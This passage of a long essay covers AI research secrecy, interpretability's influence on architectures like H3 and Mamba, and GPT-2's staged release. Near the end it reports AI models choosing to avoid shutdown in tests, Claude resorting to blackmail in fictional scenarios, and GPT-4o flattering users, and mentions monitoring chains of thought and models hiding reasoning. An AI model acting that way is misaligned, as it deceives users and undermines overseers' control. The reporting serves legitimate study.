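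How much a delay of a few months is worth depends on whether early progress compounds. Conjecture argued that it does, with a graph in which a slight improvement now brings dangerous AI much closer. Commenters pointed out that ordinary exponential growth doesn't behave this way. If capability grows at a constant rate *k*, an idea that raises it by a fraction *g* brings every later milestone forward by the same amount:

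time saved = ln(1 + g) / k

If capability doubles every year, a 10% improvement saves about seven weeks, whether it comes early or late. The "slight" improvement in Conjecture's graph was a doubling. Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that early success brings in money, which then compounds. That is possible, because extra investment might raise the growth rate *k*, but Conjecture declined to estimate the effect.

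Another commenter used rough numbers to estimate how much safety researchers should worry about accidentally helping capabilities. The commenter supposed that between 1% and 10% of AI researchers work on safety, that they speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly, and that a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety progress does good. Multiplying the three gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. The commenter thought many people in the field would replace the tenth with a number close to one, or with ten for good alignment work. At ten, the harm would equal or exceed the benefit.

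The commenter's calculation was about which projects to choose, but it also suggests that preventing every accidental contribution to capabilities would avoid harm equal to at most a tenth of the value of the safety research. A secrecy policy that slowed the research by more than a tenth would therefore do more harm than good. Demski thought that secret research was significantly slower, so anyone defending a policy like Conjecture's needs to believe that safety research helps capabilities considerably more than the commenter estimated.

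Keeping chain-of-thought prompting secret would also have had drawbacks. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the software designer Andy Matuschak takes the episode as a warning about testing, because researchers learned a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared that it could do much more than they had thought. Some users had known within weeks, but he is still right that testers who haven't heard of a trick will underestimate a model. Written reasoning also gave safety researchers something to inspect. Gwern's directory includes later papers on monitoring models through their chains of thought and on stopping them from hiding their reasoning. That work could hardly have started while only a few gamers knew the idea.

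### The policy after Conjecture

In 2023 Conjecture still cited the policy as its answer to the danger that safety research would advance AI capabilities. Staff were to review the policy at a quarterly team meeting, where they could say what had gone wrong. One reader had asked for a public report after six months, but admitted that the report might itself leak something. Outsiders still cannot tell how many secrets Conjecture had, how many leaked, or whether any of them would have mattered.

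In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Like MIRI's leaders, he had moved from guarding ideas to trying to restrict what everyone may build. Conjecture's policy names successors in case its coordinator leaves, but it sets no expiry date for secrets and does not specify who inherits the access documents if the company closes. By contrast, IBBIS, which holds the protein data, had arranged for another organisation to take over. Conjecture's former staff can rely only on their nondisclosure agreements and their own judgement to decide whether a secret from 2022 is still worth keeping.

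## How an interpretability paper fed into new model architectures

In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study, intended to help with safety, of how language models use earlier text in their input. By December, a group based mainly at Stanford had drawn on the study to design a language model that handles long texts with less computation. Until then, the worry that publishing mechanistic interpretability research would help people build more powerful AI had been mostly theoretical.

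### What an induction head does

Most language models use the transformer architecture, which relies on attention. An attention layer compares the current token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do this in parallel and can pick out different things.

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explained how two attention heads in different layers find that word. The first head adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". The second, the induction head, searches for a word that followed "cat", finds "sat", and makes it a more likely prediction. The same two steps produce "on", "the" and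 "mat". They also work on random sequences that the model never met in training, so they don't depend on memorized phrases.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting better the further it gets into a text. They tracked 34 transformers as they trained. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, and they called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

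The paper also argued that its findings mattered for safety, because a model that learns from its context is harder to predict after a long text, and an ability that forms suddenly in training could be dangerous.

### The recall tests behind H3

Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of *N* tokens takes about *N*² comparisons. A state-space model instead processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary, the state, at each token. Training it takes time proportional to *N* log *N*. If a text grows 32-fold, from 1,024 tokens to 32,768, the computation grows 1,024-fold for attention and about 48-fold for a state-space layer. In 2022, however, state-space models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

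*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) looked for the reason with two small tests inspired by Olsson and colleagues' work. In the induction head test, a special marker appears within a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and must answer "2". Random guessing scores 5% on the first test and 25% on the second.

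The existing state-space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. Suppose the layer has to learn the pair "a 3". One state-space component holds the previous token, so when "3" arrives, the layer still has a record of the preceding "a". A multiplication then lets the "3" through to a second component, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases the stored "3". An induction head achieves the same result by searching back through the text.

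The table combines the two-layer models' test scores with results from 12-layer models trained on web pages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
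| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat it. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. These had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast. The group also wrote FlashConv, an algorithm unrelated to induction heads, which made training much faster by running state-space layers more efficiently on graphics processors.

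Two other results in the table are reasons for caution about the recall tests. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but predicted web text slightly better. Adding two attention layers cut H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces from 3.0 points to 0.2. That is a single comparison between small models, but it suggests that the new design mattered mainly in models without attention layers to do the recall.

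### Hyena and Mamba

Some of the same researchers then tried to do without attention entirely. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues made the recall tests harder by using longer texts and more symbols, and used the tests to choose between designs. Each test took a few minutes at most, so they could reject a weak design before starting a large training run. On recall across 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters predicted text as well as a transformer of the same size, with 20% less training computation. The Hyena layer was also 100 times faster than an optimised attention layer on texts of 64,000 tokens, although it was slower on short ones.

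In their announcement, Poli and colleagues wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible without" earlier long-sequence models such as H3, work on a mathematical operation called long convolution, and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", citing Olsson and colleagues among others. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* brought this acknowledgement to alignment researchers, but its quotation left out the first two items, which made interpretability look like the only thing Hyena depended on.

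Mamba, the best known of these designs, followed in December 2023. Earlier state-space models updated their state the same way for every token, so they couldn't keep an important word and ignore a trivial one. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the update depend on the token. They built on intuition from a modified version of a 2016 copying task and from an induction head test, for which they cited Olsson and colleagues. Mamba passed the induction head test on texts of more than a million tokens. The version with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size at predicting language and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

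Mamba's state has a fixed size, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Mamba will fail to repeat a long enough string of random tokens, whereas a transformer can still access the original text. This is a good reason to combine the two architectures.

### Recall tests and hybrid models in 2026

Researchers still use recall tests to compare designs. The usual version is now multi-query associative recall, in which a model reads many pairs and then answers several questions about them. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) used 8,192 symbols, half keys and half values, and paired them at random so the models could not memorise the answers in training. *Muir* (2026) tested recall of pairs from up to about 250 steps earlier. *MDN* (2026) described the test as highly predictive of how well a model handles language. All three papers credit the test to Arora and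 colleagues (2023), not to Anthropic. But *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* used the test after finding a gap in "prefix-matching recall", and prefix matching is one of the two properties Olsson and colleagues used to define an induction head.

Hybrids have reached commercial use. IBM introduced its hybrid Granite 4.0 models for businesses in October 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called the world's largest open-weights model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). According to Kimi's announcement, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and can process up to a million tokens of text at once. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, described it as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier hybrid, Kimi Linear.

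K3 combines attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that needs less compute and keeps a running summary much as a state-space model does. According to *MDN*, Kimi Delta Attention is "specifically optimized for associative recall". The design of at least one leading open model therefore reflects the concern with recall that shaped H3. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true of the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because these companies do not publish their architectures.

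H3's own solution has been less successful, since developers have mostly kept some attention for recall instead of replacing it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined the internals of hybrid models and found that the full attention layers still retrieve the information, while the linear attention layers help determine what to retrieve.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted in 2023 that H3 and Hyena would "probably not shorten AI timelines much" and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The second prediction was right about H3 and Hyena, but it looks wrong if the type includes any model that replaces most of its attention layers with something more efficient, since K3 is one such model.

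The first prediction is harder to check, but Hyena's figures give a sense of scale. Needing 20% less computation is like having 1.25 times as much. If the computation behind leading models doubled every year, each later model would arrive log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 years, or about four months, earlier. The saving comes entirely from avoiding attention's comparisons, which make up a smaller share of the computation in larger models, so it would shrink as models grow but increase with longer texts. There is no sign that a leading company adopted Hyena.

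### Citation, inspiration and cause

The link here is stronger than a citation alone, since papers often cite work that had little effect on them. Fu and colleagues wrote that research on how transformers work internally had informed both H3's design and their choice of tests, and Gu and Dao also named induction heads as a source of intuition. H3 and Mamba might still have been developed without the 2022 paper.

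Much of what Fu and colleagues needed for H3 was already available. They credited the associative recall test to a 2016 paper and said that linear attention, which dates from 2020, had loosely inspired H3. H3's multiplications resemble the gates in recurrent networks of the 1990s. Gu had been developing the mathematics of state-space models since 2020, and other researchers had already combined state-space layers with attention. Anthropic had described induction heads in an earlier paper, which Fu and colleagues also cited.

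The 2022 paper mainly gave researchers another reason to take recall seriously. Fu and colleagues justified their tests by citing its argument that recall explains most in-context learning. In Bostrom's terms, the paper was closer to an attention hazard than to a data hazard, because it drew designers' attention to one of many possible weaknesses to fix but gave them no blueprint. Someone would probably have tried recall tests on state-space models soon even without the paper, so it may have brought H3 forward by months, though this is a guess that can't be tested.

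In 2023, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan commented under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. After reading the Mamba paper in 2024, he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability research has concrete effects on capabilities, and said his earlier reassurance now seemed substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because studying models through toy tasks was not a new idea.

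### The 2023 debate about publishing

In April 2023, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another alignment researcher, wrote a proposal on when to publish mechanistic interpretability research, partly because of concern on Twitter about H3. They thought publication was good by default, but not when a result would advance capabilities more than alignment. They recommended first showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publishing the rest widely.

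Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that interpretability had produced few capability gains so far, and that most progress had come from broad insights and trial and error. They did not find this very reassuring, because better tools would probably help both alignment and capabilities, and the lack of harm might only mean the tools were still weak. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact. A researcher who has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

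Their procedure might not have flagged the induction head paper. A reviewer in early 2022 would have seen a paper that explained existing transformers for safety reasons and proposed no faster design. To object, the reviewer would have had to foresee that other researchers could use a description of what attention does as a checklist for replacing it. A trusted reviewer who worked on state-space models might have foreseen this, but that reviewer would also have been well placed to build H3.

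The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan invited to comment disagreed widely. Richard Ngo thought it was straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He suspected that the objections came more from a rule against ever advancing AI capabilities than from an estimate of the harm. He also thought the field had far bigger things to worry about.

Neel Nanda, a core contributor to the induction head paper, wanted the field to be large and open. He was concerned about results that directly help people build better models, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse researchers, and that newcomers in particular worried far too much. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than deciding whether to publish, because work too harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper took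 a similar view of risky projects. He added that many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, and that these methods may be especially worth publishing.

This advice works best when researchers can foresee the danger. It is harder to apply to Nanda's own paper, because the work was valuable for interpretability and its use in architecture design became apparent only later.

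Nate Soares, whose organisation MIRI had kept most of its new research private since 2018, supported a closed network across organisations in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Its members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to matter, it would produce serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, and researchers would need to go private before then. He thought it much more important to stop people publishing research that was openly about capabilities.

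Lucius Bushnaq argued for preparing such a network early. He thought researchers might need to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without automated training. That understanding would probably also allow large capability gains, because he saw little sign that current designs were near the best possible. He suggested confidentiality agreements, legally binding or based on honour, so that organisations could collaborate. If they waited until somebody had a dangerous result, they would have to negotiate these agreements when they had the least time.

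Bushnaq seems right about timing, because trust takes time to build and a network has few downsides while there is nothing to keep secret. But nobody had a detailed plan. When Nanda asked a supporter of closed research how it could work outside a single organisation, the supporter suggested a forum where authors approve each reader, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the ideas for capabilities, but admitted they couldn't picture this working.

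The supporter liked Anthropic's research on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful", because it had inspired work like Hyena. Nanda replied that the paper could also attract many researchers to interpretability. Sharing it only within a closed network would have kept it from those researchers as well as from the people designing new architectures.

Another commenter on Soares's post argued that secrecy does more harm than people assumed, because they were picturing interpretability as a few big insights. If it is mainly software tools, they improve only when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models fairly easily. That trade is worthwhile only if developers use the tools to make models safer as well as stronger.

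### Whether interpretability has since helped models or safety

In the 2023 debate, one commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability. This was activation addition, in which researchers steer a model by adding numbers to its internal signals while it runs. Chan added one more, which worked in much the same way. The commenter believed that far more papers used interpretability to improve capabilities, and recommended studying models' values instead of their workings in general. Chan replied that it was unfair to judge interpretability researchers by how many alignment methods they had produced, because most of them were trying to understand models thoroughly.

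Two years later, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that the discovery of induction heads had led to better state-space models, including H3. He also credited interpretability with improved image recognition and better ways to steer language models. Potts was defending his own field against the charge that it is useless, so he had reason to credit it generously.

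This makes it more striking that he still could not point to a case where interpretability had made AI safer, though he thought it might help in the long run. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to find a circuit responsible for the flattery.

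Potts advised interpretability researchers to "diversify away from AI safety" and produce more concrete improvements to models. This might win the field more support, but it would also encourage more work like H3. In 2023 Nanda had said he would feel "pretty sad" if pushing hard to make models better became the high-status thing to do in mechanistic interpretability.

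## Independent researchers who post AGI design ideas

Anthropic reviews its research before publishing, and Conjecture's staff could consult a coordinator. An independent researcher has to make up her own rule and apply it to her own ideas. She usually doesn't tell anyone enough about them to get a second opinion.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AGI (a possible future AI that would learn and think by the same principles as the human brain), has explained more fully than most how he decides what to post. He decides case by case. In a reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 essay against withholding ideas, he called this approach "super annoying and stressful" and said he would never know whether he was deciding correctly. He still prefers it to a blanket policy.

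### What Byrnes publishes and what he holds back

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes a recent revision of his 15-part introduction to the subject. He argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns nearly everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, to these drives. Engineers who built an AI on the same plan would have to write its drives as a reward function, the code that scores how well things are going for the AI. If they wrote the wrong code, the AI would not care whether people lived or died, and nobody yet knows what the right code is.

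Byrnes would like many more researchers to work on reward functions. He rates this work four stars out of five as a research priority, and five when it aims narrowly at alignment. But even this topic is dual-use, since existing ideas in it include curiosity drives and reward shaping, which programmers already use to help agents learn.

He keeps some of his opinions about how engineers will build AGI to himself, because each opinion is either wrong or an information hazard. Other alignment researchers have told him they need his answers for safety research. He thinks they should work on something else until an AI researcher publishes the answer, or make plans for each possible answer. He is also reluctant to share these opinions in confidence, because he may not know the people well, they may reasonably want to publish, and he regards secrets as a burden.

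Byrnes thinks the most hazardous AI work may be theoretical neuroscience that hardly anyone notices. He expects AGI to need a major change of approach, and a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for building AGI. Someone who works out one part of that recipe may have nothing impressive to show, because the part does little without the rest. Byrnes compares this to inventing heat-resistant tiles when the fastest vehicle is a train. The tiles would not make trains faster, and newspapers would ignore them, but anyone trying to build the first rocket would search obscure journals for them.

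An alignment theorist suggested that most theoretical researchers could assume "nobody cares", since the typical paper has almost no readers and engineers ignore theory until they see a flashy demonstration. Byrnes replied that pioneers already know what they are looking for and don't need a demonstration. The theorist agreed that obscurity was a weaker defence against such people and said he would have to rethink his own work. Another reader warned that someone who publishes one harmless-looking step after another may notice the danger only at the last step, when 95% of the necessary insights are already public.

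Whether Byrnes is right depends largely on which approach produces AGI first. He estimates that brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but admits that it could come sooner or later than that. If language models get there first, his silence will have protected very little, as Herd concluded about his own theory of the brain. That looks more likely at the end of 2026 than it did when Byrnes began the series in early 2022.

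### Leake's case for posting nothing

In 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake went much further than Byrnes and urged people to stop posting AI ideas and results in public almost entirely. Leake reasoned that alignment research has to succeed before capability research does, so only its relative speed matters. An alignment method must be almost exactly right to work, whereas a slightly wrong version may still help the much larger number of people trying to build a powerful AI. Alignment also takes longer because more of its steps must be done in sequence, so speeding up both fields hurts it more.

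Leake also answered common excuses for posting ideas publicly, arguing that discussing an idea that is already public, or labelling one as dangerous, can still create an attention hazard. Leake added that small harms count, especially if everyone excuses theirs in the same way. Since no good private channel existed, Leake advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves, and suggested that anyone who found this too difficult could stop thinking about AI and play a video game instead. The main exception was work on which goals to give an AI, because it is less useful to people who only want a stronger system.

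A simple model makes the comparison more precise. Suppose AGI arrives when capability research reaches a certain total, and is safe only if alignment research has reached its own total by then. Publishing an idea saves alignment researchers some months of work, but it also brings AGI closer, which takes months away from them. Publication helps if

months of alignment work saved > months by which AGI arrives sooner

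One critic of Leake pointed out that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one. An idea that saves one person-year of work in either field would move alignment forward by about 1.2 days if it has 300 researchers, and capabilities by about three hours if it has 3,000. The critic added that if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capability research would speed up by less than 10%, but if they all stopped publishing and worked half as fast as a result, safety research would slow by 50%.

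This reply is strong for ideas that save a fixed amount of work. It is weaker for a general technique that makes every researcher or model 1% better, because that helps large and small fields by the same proportion. Leake's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Alignment researchers helped develop this method, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into a popular product. The critic doubted that it had sped up AI as much as Leake thought.

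The model is also based on the assumption that safety will come from alignment research. Someone who expects safety to come from an international ban, for example, should welcome any delay to AGI, even one that slows alignment research just as much. Leake and the critics may disagree most deeply about where safety will come from, and counting researchers does not resolve that disagreement.

Other critics thought Leake overestimated what a post can do. Leo Gao argued that there are plenty of ideas for AGI, but it is hard to know which ones are correct. Researchers have learned to ignore an idea until they see experimental results or someone with a strong reputation endorses it. He also thought it useful for alignment researchers to understand how leading capability researchers expect to reach AGI, and worried that people afraid to talk about such things would become afraid to think about them.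 Leake later explained that one aim had been to make people consider whether to post, since many were posting by default. This more modest request is reasonable.

### Withdrawal and its effect on the debate

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* treated silence as a form of "individual withdrawal", like refusing to work at AI companies or invest in them. The essay argued that withdrawal can slow AI only a little and, unlike a government ban, removes only the people who worry about AI risk. That leaves fewer of them among leading AI researchers, whose support makes governments take the risk seriously. Alignment researchers who hide their work also hide it from the people building powerful systems.

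The essay did not estimate the slowdown, so readers have to take its main comparison partly on trust. Its argument about credibility also applies better to whole careers than to single posts, since a person can publish most of her work, keep one design private and still be a respected AI researcher. The essay's author argued more convincingly in the discussion that frightened people demand strong evidence that an action will help, but accept a long chain of possibilities as evidence that it will do harm. A researcher who suspects that her memory scheme might hasten AGI through several steps should give equal weight to an equally long chain that leads to better supervision.

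Keeping design ideas private may also make public debates about AI worse. Herd suggested in 2023 that alignment researchers get confused in arguments about when AGI will come and how hard it will be to align because the answers depend on what kind of AGI people build. Those with the most detailed models of it are the least willing to describe them. One person may predict AGI in five years and another in thirty because they imagine different designs, but neither will describe theirs. They end up arguing in abstractions, and the public hears mostly from people with less detailed models.

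Herd offered this as one theory, and ordinary ignorance would also produce vague debates. But the theory does describe a real difficulty in judging Byrnes's forecasts, because critics can't examine any reasons that rest on his private opinions. One person replied to Herd with the rule of thumb that if a researcher has kept a capability idea private for more than six months, has checked that nobody else has published it and is not a genius, there is probably a good reason why capability researchers haven't published it either.

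### Millidge's four conditions

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, entered the alignment field believing in secrecy but came to think that people should use it only in exceptional cases. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he recalled many conversations with people who had supposedly dangerous ideas. When they finally shared an idea with him, he often found that it had been in the machine learning literature for years, with mixed results. They had not searched the literature because they did not intend to pursue the idea. Even a real gap in the literature may only mean that several doctoral students tried the idea and failed, since failures are hard to publish.

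Millidge also thought that secrecy rewards exaggeration. Having a dangerous secret makes a person look both brilliant and responsible, and sceptics cannot show that the secret is worthless ("it is impossible to short an infohazard"). He therefore wanted strong evidence of four things before anyone called an idea hazardous. Byrnes disputed these requirements as a general rule, but accepted that they might have been an improvement where Millidge worked.

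| Millidge's condition | Byrnes's objection |
| --- | --- |
| It advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference | The danger also depends on who is speaking, and to whom |
| It works on real systems at scale | Early parts of a new approach may show no results |
| The field does not already know about it | Someone has probably already proposed the next breakthrough without convincing people |
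| It has no bearing on safety | A researcher can often wait for somebody else to publish |

Byrnes's point about speakers implies that posting is safer for most independents. Many people have theories about AGI, so a stranger who announces that memory is the key is unlikely to influence much research. The same claim could redirect a good deal of research if it came from a keynote speaker or a major funder, or arrived with working code. But a researcher who later becomes well known will also attract readers to her old posts.

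Byrnes's objections apply most strongly to the second condition. The first rocket parts would fail it, and so would any single piece of a theory of the brain. It is also awkward to apply, because few independent researchers can afford a large experiment, and one who succeeded would have working code, which is more dangerous than the idea. But without the condition, any speculation could count as a hazard, which was Millidge's complaint. For an idea about existing systems, a literature search and a small private test are a fair compromise. For a piece of a future approach, the researcher can only estimate how likely the approach is to work, and most such approaches don't work.

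Byrnes's objection to the third condition fits the history of chain-of-thought prompting, which most researchers ignored when it first became public. It matters whether people believe an idea as well as whether they have heard of it.

The fourth condition would exempt almost every idea an alignment researcher is likely to have, including the memory scheme. Byrnes asks instead whether capability researchers will find and publish the idea before AGI arrives. If so, he may leave it alone, even if it has some value for safety, and resume the work once it is public. He loses little by waiting if he has other important things to do, and nothing if the idea turns out to be wrong. But this assumes somebody will publish. A leading company could use an idea in secret for years, and the person waiting to discuss it would have no way of knowing. Waiting is also a poor fit for the memory scheme, because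 its readable records protect people only if developers adopt them, and a rival who published the performance gain might leave the records out.

### Attempts to build private channels

Independent researchers have repeatedly asked for an option between posting publicly and staying silent. porby's *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022) imagines a researcher with no contacts who discovers a trick that lets a small model trained on a home workstation beat a much larger one. The trick might help with safety, but telling the wrong person could bring AGI much closer. The researcher's best option seems to be a panicked email to Yudkowsky.

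porby proposed a central hub that would be easy to submit to and hard to read from. Anyone could send in a question, a paper or code. Readers would need approval, with stricter approval for more sensitive material, and would sign confidentiality contracts. Some of them would watch for new submissions and tell researchers when their work overlapped.

porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it caught on, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had. porby also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit nothing they wouldn't publish openly. There were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of coordinating across the different levels of access. Few people were both knowledgeable and trusted enough to do it, and paying them would have meant taking them away from research.

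In early 2023 another independent researcher suggested a simpler arrangement, in which a safety organisation would open its private workspace to outsiders who signed a nondisclosure agreement. The researcher recognised that few people would qualify, because academics need to publish, and that each new member would add a risk of leaks. When Leake's post revived the subject, commenters suggested encrypted posts, and a forum that would record who opened each sensitive post and freeze the accounts of people who read too many. Others replied that users lose their encryption keys and that readers can take screenshots. One also feared that spies could join any community big enough to solve alignment, and that dividing the community tightly enough to keep them out would make it too dull to solve anything.

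IBBIS controlled access to one known set of protein data, which is easier than what a hub for AGI ideas would have to do: judge submissions on any subject from unknown people. Millidge doubted that even a good panel of insiders would be enough, since Einstein was a patent clerk and would have been outside any such group in physics.

In practice, independent researchers rely on acquaintances for second opinions. porby advised a newcomer to meet people through training programmes and polite messages, and to consider dropping questionable lines of work, as porby had done several times. The advice is sensible, but it makes the people with the fewest contacts, who most need a second opinion, the most likely to abandon a good idea.

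### AI models as readers

Human readers may overlook an obscure post, but companies collect web pages in bulk to train language models. As a possible response, *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses taking new descriptions of how AI might cause harm off the public internet and sending them only to people who can act on them. It notes that researchers outside the major organisations would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously.

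One worry is that a model might learn something useful from a post, such as how its developers plan to monitor it. A separate worry is that it might pick up expectations about how AIs behave and then act on them. Researchers have recently gathered evidence on the second.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models that differed only in how much text about AI their training data contained. They described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many goals. For about two thirds of the questions, the team had written synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

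| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but bad examples had much less effect than good ones. Adding bad examples made no difference on the questions without matching documents. After the kind of further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good examples lasted through this training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

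Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, roughly as much as two million posts of 2,000 words each, so one more gloomy post would be a tiny fraction of that amount. However, their models were small and were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in its commercial model Claude, which had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had not covered such situations, so it fell back on expectations from its earlier training, most likely from science fiction. Adding documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Euronews (2026) quoted Anthropic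 blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment shows that new text can change the behaviour, but not which earlier text caused it.

Stories can influence a model's behavior even when they aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories about human characters. The AI assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled, so a helpful character influenced it more than a dismissive one. If ordinary fiction can shape models this way, silence on alignment forums would remove only a small part of the influence.

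Developers are much better placed than people who write posts to keep those posts out of training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposed that developers leave out the main alignment forums and machine learning papers. Forums can help by blocking the programs that collect training data, but the main ones were not doing so in 2024, according to *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*. Writers can add a canary string, a distinctive code that asks developers to filter out a page, but developers may ignore it. Filtering out alignment research may also make a model worse at helping with it.

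The evidence gives independent researchers little reason to avoid discussing AI risk in general. It is less informative about posts that contain a detailed design or a specific weakness in a monitoring method, where the danger is that a model might learn from them. Researchers who rely on few people noticing their posts have the most to reconsider, because an AI has time to read everything they post.

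## What AI companies publish, from GPT-2 to 2026

AI companies also have to decide which ideas to publish, but they can build and sell models based on their ideas. They can therefore withhold models as well as ideas, and can profit from keeping both private. In February 2019 OpenAI took the then unusual step of withholding a language model, GPT-2, because people might misuse it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

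OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any text for several paragraphs, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce fake or abusive social media posts, and automate spam and phishing.

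OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with code for generating text. It withheld the larger models' weights (their trained parameters), the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI did not adopt a "staged release" until May, when it decided to publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each.

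| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of all four models' writing, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A model legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

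Synced (2019) reported the final stage of GPT-2's release on 5 November. Before then, OpenAI had given the full model to four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed its writing, and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect writing from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI also watched for misuse of the smaller models and warned that it might change its plan if it found any.

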